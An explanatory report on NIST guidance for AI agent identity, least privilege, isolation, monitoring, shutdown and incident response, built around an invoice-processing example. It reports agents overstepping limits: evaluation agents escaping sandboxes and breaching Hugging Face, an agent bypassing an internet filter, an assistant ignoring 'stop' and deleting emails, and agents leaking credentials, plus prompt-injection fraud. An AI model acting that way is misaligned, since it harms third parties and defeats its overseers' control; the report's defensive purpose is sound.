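NIST published ten design principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Harold Booth and three co-authors. The principles grew out of a 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which NIST asked how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to revoke an agent's keys. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

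In Biometric Update's summary, the ten tenets together require the following:

- Each agent has an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The rules on what the agent may do are separate from the process by which it decides what to try.
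- A record of its actions shows any tampering, and the agent cannot alter it.

The phrase "when the stakes rise" doesn't set a threshold. NIST expects organisations to apply the tenets according to the risk of an agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can access. The invoice company would have to set the threshold itself, based on how it sorts actions, with payments and bank changes going to a person.

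Some agents can ask the user for more information mid-task, and in the August post Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent could use this feature to collect passwords. They also mention approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce the number of requests.

The tenets are meant to work together. Biometric Update gives the example of the confused deputy, the kind of attack that changed the supplier's bank details. Stopping it requires delegation, least privilege, a separate policy, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. At the invoice company, the employee would delegate only the processing of invoices, so the agent's token for that task would not cover bank details. The hidden text in the email could not rewrite the policy, because the policy is outside the model. The register would then reject the change every time, whatever the email said.

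NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans to run demonstrations with commercial products and publish a practice guide with example designs at the end of the project. An operator that buys an "agent identity" product before the guide comes out should ask which tenets the product meets and try to make it violate the ones that matter most for the operator's agent.

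NIST's control overlays are closer to a checklist, and NIST plans to cover agents in IR 8605D. Until that volume is out, operators can start from the general SP 800-53 catalogue, which has controls for most of the measures discussed here: AC-6 on least privilege, SC-7(5) on blocking network traffic by default, AU-9 on protecting logs and CP-9 on backups. The catalogue does not explain how to apply these controls to software that chooses its own steps, so an overlay for agents would need to do so.

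### Less access, for less time

Under least privilege, the invoice agent could open the supplier register but not the payroll, and could mark an invoice as matched but not edit a phone number. Its access could also end when the daily run ends.

Traditional permissions are often too coarse to limit an agent to a specific action. A login that allows payments usually allows any payment. NIST points to a newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows much narrower permissions. For example, an access token could authorize only one payment of $4,200 to one supplier.

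NIST's question about unpredictable agents has no complete answer yet. A practical approach is to start the agent with too little access and check which refused requests the work needed. Someone then has to decide on each addition and remove those the agent no longer uses, or its access will only grow.

Least privilege must limit what an agent can read as well as what it can change. Suppose several departments share an agent that can search every company file and is instructed to show each employee only what they may see. A user might persuade it to reveal salaries. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute propose checking the user's permissions when the agent fetches the data, so that forbidden files never reach the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises their guidance.

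They also warn against giving one agent access to sensitive data, a way to communicate with the outside and exposure to untrusted content. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an injected instruction. The invoice company could split the work between one agent that reads emails and has no other tools, and another that prepares payments and never sees an email. The reading agent would pass on only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, in fixed fields. It would have no field for new bank details from a hidden paragraph. A false amount could still get through, so the company would have to keep checking invoices against purchase orders.

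Short-lived credentials protect against theft. Many keys and tokens work for whoever holds them, and NIST notes that people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. If a token expires after ten minutes, a thief who finds it in yesterday's log cannot use it. Tying the token to a secret key that stays with the agent's software makes a copied token useless even before it expires. Neither measure helps against a hijacked agent, which holds a valid token and can request another when it expires.

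Agents leaked secrets in tests by the identity company Okta, according to SC Media's *Phishing the agent*. One agent, asked to fill in a form for an invented business, entered all its stored passwords and keys, although nobody had requested them. Another refused to reveal a token in a chat, then posted a screenshot that showed it. Okta has a commercial interest in these results because it sells identity controls, and the tests don't measure how often agents leak secrets in ordinary use. They do support the simple precaution of having a separate program hold the credentials and add them to each request after it leaves the model, so that the model never receives them.

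These measures all assume that the operator knows where its credentials are. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit a weakness or find a forgotten login. The token in the PocketOS case was of this kind, since it was in a file unrelated to the task.

### Isolation and rules outside the model

Isolation limits what an agent can reach if the other controls fail. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, describes a layered version in *Secure Agent Harness Execution*. Each agent runs in its own virtual machine, never on an employee's computer. The network blocks all outgoing traffic except to a few required destinations, such as the model provider, and a proxy inspects and records the allowed traffic. A malicious command can then wreck the virtual machine but has no general route to the internet or to the company's other systems.

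Isolation is weak wherever a route out remains open. In September 2026 an agent in a training run at OpenAI bypassed a filter on internet address lookups and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Such a filter blocks a website by refusing to look up its address, so by itself it cannot stop a program that connects another way. The invoice agent needs access to the mailbox and the payment system to do its job, so isolation can protect only other systems.

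Fixed rules control the routes that have to stay open. A policy engine checks each tool call before it runs and refuses it unless one of the operator's rules allows it. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider this default refusal the most important design pattern for securing agents, and name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as existing engines. At the invoice company, a rule might allow a payment only if the supplier has an open purchase order, the amount matches the order and a valid approval is attached.

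A rule that exists only in an agent's instructions can be lost. *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, a response to NIST's project, gives a second-hand account of an incident from February 2026. The director of AI alignment at Meta had told her OpenClaw assistant to confirm before acting, but it deleted hundreds of her emails anyway. The assistant had condensed its earlier conversation to save space, and the condensed version left out the instruction. A policy engine keeps its rules in its own files, so nothing the agent forgets can affect them.

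A policy engine will still approve a harmful call that satisfies every rule, such as a payment for goods that never arrived. The engine can also fail. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a vendor's commentary, discusses whether agents should then stop or continue unchecked, and notes that either choice has drawbacks. The invoice company can decide this separately for each action. If the engine fails, the agent could keep reading emails while a clerk enters the day's 18 payments by hand.

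### Capping and reversing the damage

A transaction limit works even when the reviewer, the software and the supplier register are all wrong, because it requires no judgement about whether a payment is genuine. Suppose the payment system refuses any payment above $10,000 from the agent, and employees enter larger ones themselves. If three fraudulent payments got past review, the company would lose at most $30,000, compared with up to $300,000 under the earlier rule, which let one reviewer approve payments of up to $100,000. Three is only the yearly average, so the company should be able to afford a loss of up to $100,000 in a year when all ten fraudulent payments get through.

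The agent's daily total also needs a limit. With an illustrative limit of $60,000 a day, a fraud that nobody notices for five working days could cost up to $300,000. The largest possible loss is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before discovery, so the company can reduce it by lowering the limit or checking its payments sooner.

Changes to bank details need their own limit. If the packaging supplier is due twelve payments of $4,200 over the next month, one fraudulent change that review misses would redirect $50,400, even though every payment would be well under $10,000. To limit the loss to $4,200, the payment system could allow one payment to a new account and hold the rest until the supplier confirms by phone that the money arrived.

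The company can undo changes to records through rollback, which means restoring an earlier version. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend backups that nobody can alter, kept in storage that the agent's credentials cannot access. It is often hard to know what to restore. If an agent makes 80 record changes a day and somebody notices a problem on the tenth day, it will have made 800 changes, and employees will have edited the same register during that time. Restoring the whole register to its state ten days earlier would erase their work too. If each change carries the agent's identity and the session it came from, the company can reverse only the suspect changes.

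Rollback cannot recall an email, erase a competitor's knowledge of a price list or force a bank to return money. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, a survey by the backup company Rubrik found that 88% of security leaders wanted an undo button for agents' actions. For actions that cannot be undone, the nearest substitute is a delay before they take effect.

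### Why layers do not always multiply

Multiplying the miss rates of several controls gives their combined miss rate only if they fail independently. Suppose three controls each miss 10% of harmful payments. If their failures are independent, all three will miss one harmful payment in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). With ten harmful requests a year, one would get past all three about once a century.

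Now suppose that half of each control's misses have a single cause that defeats all three at once. All three then fail together in about 5% of cases, and a harmful payment gets through every two years on average. Each control is as good as before, but the combined miss rate is about fifty times higher than multiplying the individual miss rates suggested.

The supplier register is such a cause at the invoice company. The clerk and the matching software both compare the account on the payment form with the register, and the payment system reads the register again before it pays. Once an attacker has changed the register, all three checks accept the wrong account, and so would a fourth check against the register. A call to the supplier uses a different source of information, and the payment limit works without any information about the account.

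To find shared causes of failure, the company can take its controls in pairs and ask what single event would disable both. One administrator's password may give access to the policy rules, the payment limits and the logs. The agent and the software that monitors it may run on the same model. The backups may be in the same cloud account as the data. Crane feared for a time that PocketOS had lost its backups for a similar reason. Separating these usually costs less than adding another control of the same kind.

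### Watching an agent that acts without waiting

The invoice agent performs 900 reads and drafts and 80 record changes a day without approval. A person can only watch these actions and step in, which is human-on-the-loop oversight. This requires a usable record of what the agent does, an alert that arrives in time and a working way to stop it.

The log should cover the following:

- the agent's identity, the employee it is acting for and the instruction it received
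- every tool call and its result, including calls that the policy engine refused
- the outside material the agent had read before each call
- the old and new values of each record it changed
- every credential it received or tried to use

Refused calls deserve particular attention because an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions may be under attack or may have drifted from its task. The company can also plant a canary, a decoy that no legitimate task involves, such as a dummy supplier that appears on no invoice. Any attempt to open that supplier's record should trigger an alert.

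For other alerts, the company has to know what normal work looks like. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of data on the riskiest agents before adjusting the alerts. Those agents would then run for a month with poorly tuned alerts. The company could avoid this by requiring approval for the 80 record changes during the first month and only observing them afterwards.

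Even a good alert may come too late. Suppose a malfunctioning agent makes one tool call per second. If the alert takes one minute to arrive, the person on duty needs five minutes to understand it, and the stop takes another minute, the agent will have made 420 calls. Crane reported that the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

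Hiring faster observers will not close this gap. The operator can let software stop the agent when it crosses a clear line, such as opening the dummy supplier's record, and leave the investigation to a person. The operator can also delay the effects of the agent's actions. If edits to supplier records take effect only after an hour, seven minutes is soon enough. On-the-loop oversight is therefore reasonable only for actions that the operator can delay or undo.

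The stop itself needs thought, because each method leaves something running.

| Method | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Typing "stop" to the agent | Nothing reliably | Everything, if the model does not comply |
| Pausing the scaffolding | New tool calls from that agent | Payments already submitted, and other copies of the agent |
| Suspending the agent's identity and revoking its tokens | Access to systems that check them on each request | Use of stray credentials, and access to systems that check only at login |
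| Blocking outgoing network traffic | Contact with outside systems | Changes to systems inside the company |
| Holding payments at the bank | Money that has not yet left | Changes to records |

The Meta director's assistant ignored her when she typed "stop", and she regained control only by physically disconnecting the hardware. A company's agent is more likely to run in a data centre where nobody on duty can unplug the machine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that NIST's workshop participants also warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that works through several connected services. The invoice company should therefore be able to use the last four methods together.

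The company should also decide beforehand who may use them. Robert Saul, who manages an incident response team at AWS, advises organisations to list each AI system's credentials and write a decision tree for containment before an incident. In slides for NIST, Saul (2026) includes two questions for the tree: what the organisation can isolate without breaking its operations, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. Stopping the invoice agent needlessly would mean a day of manual payments. That disruption is small enough to let any clerk stop the agent without permission, but a manager should decide whether to restart it.

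Many companies seem far from this. Zuplo cites a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks in which 60% of organisations could not quickly shut down a misbehaving agent and 55% could not cut AI systems off from the wider network. Both firms sell products in this area, so the exact percentages deserve caution. An operator can test how quickly it can shut down its own agent by stopping it during a quiet period and timing how long the last tool call takes to fail.

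### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but operators of finished products can use them too. The National Law Review describes five phases.

| Phase | Practices | Main measures |
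|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Least privilege, strict lists of permitted network destinations, means of rapid shutdown, drills |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | A defined scope for each agent, monitoring at several levels, canaries, attacks on one's own monitors |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserved evidence, automatic shutdown, a pause for similar agents, revoked credentials |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuilding from verified versions, and tests of the controls before restart |
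| Report | 8 to 10 | Notice to affected parties and government, and public information where appropriate |

The agencies also define a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either the limits the operator placed on the task or its means of human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so breaking into another company can count even if the operator never wrote a rule against it. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

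An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because the agent was following an attacker's instruction. The bank details fraud would therefore be an ordinary security incident, whereas the deletion at PocketOS, which no attacker prompted, looks much more like a control incident.

The distinction helps an agency that wants to study agents that depart from their task on their own. It is less useful during an incident, when a company sees only that its agent has changed a bank account and may need days to find the email responsible. The company should stop the agent and preserve the evidence the same way in both cases. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A of its incident response guide for security incidents involving AI, and possibly a separate Part B for misuse and malfunctions.

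### The laboratories' incidents of 2026

The practices followed a summer in which several AI companies said their models had escaped test environments, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, which cites CyberScoop. In the largest case, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out during an evaluation of hacking skills, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

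The research organisation METR published its investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. On that account, nobody had told them to break in, so the attack fits the agencies' later definition of a control incident.

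OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began, and the victim had gone public before OpenAI made the connection. The shared board also shows how separation can fail. Putting each of the 1,200 agents in its own sandbox does not isolate them if they can all reach the same channel. The practices recommend investigating and pausing similar agents after an incident, which makes sense if those agents may depart from their tasks in the same way.

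Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

Unlike an ordinary deployment, these cases involved developers testing how well their models could hack, and CISA describes the practices as aimed particularly at advanced agents "with reduced safeguards". The invoice agent has a narrow task, few tools and a model with its safeguards in place, so the laboratories' record can't be used to estimate how often it would break out. The cases are better evidence about the people in charge, since two of the world's leading AI developers left gaps in their own test environments. A company with fewer specialists should expect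 to leave some too. The agencies similarly tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

### Restoring the agent's access

After an incident, the invoice company will face pressure to switch the agent back on because invoices keep arriving. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that a system brought back "before its behavior is validated is not recovered". Based on the agencies' advice, the company could proceed as follows.

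1. Save the logs, the agent's notes and its settings before anyone repairs anything.
2. Revoke every credential the agent used or could have read, including those that belong to other systems.
3. Reinstall the scaffolding and tools from verified versions, and remove any notes that came from the malicious email.
4. Send the original harmful tool call directly to the policy engine and confirm that it refuses.
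5. Replay the whole incident, email included, to see whether the agent still falls for it.
6. Test the log, the alerts, the limits and the stop.
7. Have a named manager record the remaining risk and the decision to restart.

One refusal is enough at step 4 because the policy engine follows fixed rules. Step 5 needs many repeats because the model's responses vary, which is also why NIST's workshop participants considered AI incidents hard to reproduce. If the agent ignores the email in 60 independent replays, the company can rule out a failure rate above about 5% for that email, but it has learned little about how the agent would handle a different one.

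The agent's access can return in stages, starting with reading and drafting, then record changes with approval, and then payments under a lower limit. If the agent needed only one or two of its old permissions during the early stages, it may not need the others back.

### People outside the organisation

When an agent harms someone other than its operator, that person may have no log, no contract and no idea that an agent was involved. In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes (2026) argues that the October practices leave such victims exposed. He criticises the delays in detection and notification and discusses a case involving a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells cloud security and incident response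 services, so he has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims to prepare.

The practices do cover third parties, so the criticism goes too far if it means that they don't. The National Law Review reports that they call for notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and for sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. But the practices are voluntary and address the organisation that runs the agent, so a victim cannot use them to demand a transcript. An operator can also notify victims only after it has noticed the incident. Hugging Face had to deal with the July attack for days before OpenAI traced it.

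If an agent gets into a system like the Medicare portal, working out which patients to warn requires both the developer's transcripts of what the agent did and the portal operator's knowledge of whose data was stored there. The patients have no relationship with the developer. A bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA, but it covers only a small part of the market.

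Organisations can do some of this preparation themselves. In a self-assessment from the SANS Institute, they check whether their incident plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers. The invoice company could put the same points into its contract with the agent's supplier, with a deadline for notice and a right to the relevant logs. If its own agent has altered the packaging supplier's record, the company also has to phone its other suppliers before the next payment run, because their records may be wrong too.

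## Supervising AI that does security work

When participants in NIST's workshops asked for a human in the loop, they were talking about AI used for cybersecurity. Much of this work takes place in a security operations centre (SOC), where analysts watch an organisation's networks and decide whether each alert is a real intrusion. AI can sort the alerts and collect evidence about them. It can also respond, for example by blocking an account or cutting a machine off from the network.

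When a security agent responds to an attack, both waiting for approval and acting at once can do harm, a conflict the invoice agent rarely faces. A supplier's payment can wait until three o'clock, but an intruder with a stolen login can keep copying files while an approval request sits in a queue. If the agent acts at once, it may block the wrong account and stop an employee from working, or isolate the wrong server and shut down a service that customers depend on.

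### A suspected stolen login

Suppose the invoice company also runs a security agent that reads login records and can suspend accounts. At 2:10 a.m. someone uses the accounts clerk's login from a country where the company has no staff, then starts downloading supplier contracts. The clerk may be working while on holiday, or a criminal may have the password. The table compares two possible responses, with illustrative times.

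| | Suspend first, then review | Permanent lockout after approval |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The agent ends the clerk's sessions and suspends the account for an hour | The agent sends an approval request to the analyst on call |
| Intruder's remaining access, if the login is stolen | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Clerk's lost time, if the alert is false | 30 minutes, until the analyst restores the account | None if the analyst rejects the request, a day if the analyst approves it |

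Suppose the company gets 100 such alerts a year, of which 10 are real. Waiting for approval gives intruders 300 minutes of access, while suspending first gives them 10 but makes employees lose 2,700 minutes to the 90 false alarms. Suspending first is therefore better if a minute of an intruder's access does the company more than about nine times as much harm as a lost minute of an employee's time. That is very probably true for a login that opens supplier contracts.

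The same reasoning gives a rule for any account. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *I* the cost of a minute of an intruder's access and *E* the cost of a minute of wrongful suspension. If the access and the suspension would last about equally long, suspending the account before asking a person is cheaper when *pI* > (1 − *p*)*E*, or equivalently when *p* > *E*/(*E* + *I*). With *E* at $1 and *I* at $99, the agent should suspend the clerk's account at any probability above 1%. For an account that runs the company's order system, where a suspension costs $300 a minute in lost sales, the threshold rises to about 75%. At a probability of 10%, the agent should therefore suspend the clerk's account first but ask a person before suspending the order system's account.

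Once the suspension has removed the intruder, a permanent lockout adds almost no protection, but it would make the clerk lose a day if the alert were false. The analyst can therefore take the time to phone the clerk, which is safer than sending an email that an intruder might read.

The suspension has to end existing sessions and revoke tokens, because an intruder may stay logged in if only the password changes. The company also needs a rule for when nobody reviews the case within the hour. An intruder can wait out a suspension that lapses, but renewing it indefinitely would in effect let the agent impose a permanent lockout without approval. Extending the suspension while the system calls a second analyst avoids both problems.

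The agent could also start with a milder step by asking for a second proof of identity. This takes a genuine clerk a few seconds, but it fails if the intruder can trick the clerk into approving the prompt.

### What the Cyber AI Profile says under Defend

In the preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues spread their advice on overseeing defensive AI across many subcategories. They give each subcategory a proposed priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational, which they stress does not mean low). These entries are the most relevant to the stolen login.

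| Subcategory | Priority | Advice under Defend |
|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-05, services the organisation depends on | 2 | Human-in-the-loop checks, plus confidence thresholds to show whether an output is "reliable enough to act upon" |
| GV.PO-01, policy | 1 | "human review to combat false negatives and false positives before risk decisions are made" |
| GV.RR-02, responsibilities | 1 | Named responsibility for AI-driven actions such as "automated blocking" |
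| GV.OV-03, performance | 2 | Measurement of "precision, recall, and human overrides rates" |
| PR.IR-01, network access | 2 | "human approval or policy-based checks" before an AI system changes the network or uses its privileges |
| DE.AE-02, analysis of events | 2 | Human review to supplement the AI's actions and "avoid noise chasing" |
| RS.MA-02, triage of incident reports | 1 | "Human review and validation" to make sure that responses are appropriate |
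| RS.MI-01, containment | 3 | A way of "rapidly disabling the autonomy/privileges of a compromised AI agent" |

The word "or" in PR.IR-01 allows a fixed policy to take the place of a person. For example, a rule could let the agent suspend ordinary accounts for an hour. GV.PO-01 seems stricter, but it is unclear whether a temporary suspension counts as a "risk decision" under it, so an operator has to settle this in its own policy.

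The draft gives no figure for the confidence threshold. The formula above is one way to choose it, but it works only if the agent's scores are accurate. About 80% of the alerts that the agent scores at 80% should be real, and the company can check this against its closed cases.

Precision is the share of alerts that are real, which is 10% in the example. Recall is the share of real attacks that trigger an alert. Under GV.OV-01, organisations should check whether AI reduces false positives without missing more attacks. NIST reports that participants at the first workshop had raised the same concern and wanted measurable benchmarks for both kinds of error.

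A May 2026 mock-up in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) gives agents much more freedom. It shows how the entry on identities and credentials, PR.AA-01, might read with agents added. In the version NIST prefers, agents can automatically demand further proof of identity, revoke tokens, lock accounts or restrict access, with a "high degree of autonomy in applying defense measures". That version doesn't mention human approval or distinguish a short suspension from a permanent lockout. The phrase "temporary account lockout" appears only in an alternative version.

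NIST made the mock-up to show a format, and the subcategories on human review would still apply. But an operator who read only this entry could conclude that an agent may lock people out indefinitely without asking anyone. The next draft could prevent this by adding a time limit and a reference to PR.IR-01.

### Field studies of analysts using AI

The most detailed evidence on how analysts treat an agent's work comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). It describes 14 months of fieldwork at a university SOC, where two doctoral students worked as analysts and built an AI assistant. The assistant investigates an alert by querying the SOC's systems, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. All its tools are read-only, so it cannot block anything.

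Six experienced analysts used the assistant during the last four months. Banstola and colleagues compared its drafts with the reports the analysts filed on 108 alerts. The analysts reused at least part of the text in 91% of cases, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommended action in 69%.

| Assistant's verdict | Alerts | Analyst agreed | Analyst removed the recommended action |
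|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |

Analysts closed 26 of the 40 uncertain cases as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same kind of traffic, from a tool that makes a private device reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often run such tools, but no system the assistant could query recorded this. In seven other cases, the assistant labelled the activity malicious and the analyst labelled it benign. The researchers classed one of these as a clear error by the assistant and the other six as judgement calls.

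Analysts removed the recommended action in 34 cases, but in two of them somebody had already carried it out. In the other 32, about 30% of all the alerts, the assistant would have done something the analysts considered unnecessary if it had been able to act on its own recommendations. This is a good reason to start with brief, reversible actions.

However, the analysts' decisions cannot be treated as ground truth, because the analysts had seen the assistant's reasoning before they decided and nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts. The analysts never added an action that the assistant had not recommended, and they accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but the study cannot show whether the analysts would have noticed an intrusion that the assistant had dismissed.

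Under GV.PO-01, human review is meant to combat false negatives, but a reviewer who sees only the alerts that the AI passes on cannot catch an attack it has dismissed. Random checks of dismissed alerts help little when attacks are rare. If an agent dismisses 10,000 alerts a year and five are real attacks, checking 500 of them each year would find one attack every four years on average. Seeding the alerts with imitation attacks would reveal a weakness much sooner.

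Analysts used the assistant much more once they could see its original evidence. In the first four weeks or so, they used it on only three alerts, and one analyst insisted on repeating its searches by hand. The researchers then had a separate program attach screenshots of each source the assistant consulted. Over the next two months, analysts used it on 105 alerts and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them. The model could have invented a search result in its text, but not the screenshots, because the separate program produced them. The comparison is weak because there were only three earlier cases, but it supports the advice to show reviewers original evidence alongside an agent's summary.

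Banstola and colleagues also estimate that the most frequent users saved 30% to 50% of their time per alert. They measured this against the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes, which may be inaccurate. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 alerts and chose when to use the assistant. The researchers were also evaluating their own software.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of an earlier kind of tool. It covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to ChatGPT-4 over ten months, an average of about seven per analyst a month. The analysts used the chatbot mainly to understand technical data and build up context. SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs* reports that they kept the important judgements for themselves, but they could not have delegated a lockout to a chatbot.

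Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, ran the study with eSentire, a company that sells security monitoring, in eSentire's centres in Ireland and Canada. According to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, analysts preferred evidence that supported their own decisions, and a follow-up will use two years of data. The findings are useful for understanding what analysts choose to ask, but they don't show whether the answers led to better decisions.

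Two experiments come closer to measuring accuracy. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, tested 58 people who were not security experts. Working with a language model, the 34 who looked for fraudulent emails raised fewer false alarms, and the 24 who looked for intrusions missed fewer intrusions. The other experiment, which Banstola and colleagues summarise, involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written entirely by AI often left out critical details or contained errors, while those analysts wrote with AI took less effort and were easier to read.

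None of these studies tested an agent that suspends accounts or isolates machines, though companies already sell such products. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that vendors increasingly market autonomous AI for SOCs while researchers know little about how practitioners use it. A buyer should therefore ask for the product's false alarm and miss rates, and check those rates on its own alerts.

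### Attacks on the defending AI

A security agent has to read text that attackers can write. Login records contain whatever username a stranger typed, and alerts can include email subjects, file names and web addresses that an attacker chose. Any of these could carry an indirect prompt injection, hidden instructions that might lead the agent to dismiss a real intrusion as routine maintenance or suspend an employee who has done nothing wrong.

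An attacker can also misuse automatic containment without any hidden instructions. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so a stranger who knows the username can lock out its owner. An agent that locks accounts in response to subtler signs of theft can be tricked in the same way. An attacker who imitated those signs on fifty accounts could stop fifty people from working. A flood of false alerts could also keep the analysts busy while the real intrusion happens elsewhere.

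The assistant's one clear error at the university shows how easily text in an alert can mislead a model even when nobody intends it. The alert was about a computer that had contacted a harmless website, and it included a background link about a known piece of malware. The assistant reported the malware as if it had been on the computer, although it had written in its draft that no matching activity had been found there. An attacker could try to cause the same confusion on purpose.

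Under GV.OC-05, Megas and colleagues recommend human-in-the-loop checks against such manipulation. These checks work only if the reviewer sees more than the agent's summary. The company can also require evidence from a source that outsiders cannot write to, such as the login system's record of which device connected. In the stolen login case, a fixed rule could allow a suspension only if that record shows an unfamiliar device, regardless of the other text in the alert.

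### How much autonomy a defending agent should have

The main argument for more autonomy is that attacks are getting faster. Megas and colleagues expect the speed and scale of AI-enabled attacks to make countermeasures harder to apply within typical timelines. They describe agents that carry out successive phases of an attack, from exploring a network to stealing credentials and collecting data. Suppose an intruder with a stolen login once needed an hour to reach a company's contracts, and an agent now needs five minutes. An analyst who takes 30 minutes to approve a lockout could once have prevented the theft but would now be too late.

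Opponents can reply that a faster attacker does not make the defender's software more accurate. If nine out of ten alerts are false, an agent that acts on all of them locks out nine employees for every intruder. Such an agent could also isolate every laptop within minutes if a routine software update made them all look infected. Analysts seem to prefer a supporting role for AI, which *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes as a consistent finding of earlier studies. Another concern is that analysts who rarely investigate will lose the skill to do it.

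The need for speed is a convincing reason to let an agent briefly suspend ordinary accounts, where a few minutes matter and a mistake is easy to undo. It doesn't justify letting an agent impose permanent lockouts, because the urgency ends once the intruder has lost access. For essential systems, the answer depends on how much harm an interruption would do, so a hospital would set its threshold very differently from an online shop.

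A limit on the number of actions can contain the damage from a faulty or manipulated agent. The invoice company could let its security agent suspend five accounts an hour and require a person's approval for the sixth. A real attack on many accounts would also reach the limit, but an analyst who saw the pattern could raise the limit with one decision. The agent should have no power over on-call analysts' accounts, since those analysts may have to reverse its mistakes. Automatic suspension then won't protect those accounts, so they need stronger login methods, such as physical security keys.

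## Training the people who oversee agents

NIST's workshop accounts don't specify what training should cover, but an operator can work it out by listing what each person has to do around the agent, then testing whether they can do it. For example, an analyst who gets a call at night has to decide whether a colleague's login has been stolen, and an accounts clerk has to decide whether to phone a supplier before approving a change. A general course on how AI works would not prepare either of them for these decisions.

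### What each role has to be able to do

| Role | What the person must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who gives the agent a task | State the task, its limits and what a finished result looks like | Rewrite a vague instruction, then run both versions in a test copy of the system |
| Reviewer | Find evidence that does not come from the agent, and refuse if it is missing | Judge a mixed queue of harmful and harmless practice requests |
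| Security analyst | Reach a verdict from the original records, and undo a wrongful suspension | Judge closed cases in which someone has switched some of the AI's verdicts |
| Engineer who sets permissions | Name everything a credential permits, and show that forbidden calls fail | Find one excessive permission planted in a test agent |
| Manager who accepts the risk | Interpret a catch rate, set a tolerable loss and decide on a restart | Decide what to do about an invented test report, and give reasons |

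Suppose an employee at the invoice company tells the agent to tidy up the supplier list. The agent could merge duplicate entries or delete every supplier without a recent invoice, and the employee may not have decided which is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, and found that users' criteria for a correct result were subjective and changed. Employees should therefore practise writing down their criteria before the agent starts.

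Overseers should also learn when to leave approval to someone else. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user often has to pursue a goal while judging whether the agent's steps are safe. For example, an employee who wants the supplier list finished by noon is poorly placed to question a deletion.

The hard part for reviewers is knowing which check would show whether an agent's work is correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study of 36 people who oversaw agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

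A test for reviewers should therefore record the evidence behind each decision. A clerk who rejects a false bank account because the email contains a spelling mistake has made the right decision, but the same check will fail against a careful criminal. Asking the clerk how confident they feel after a course would reveal very little.

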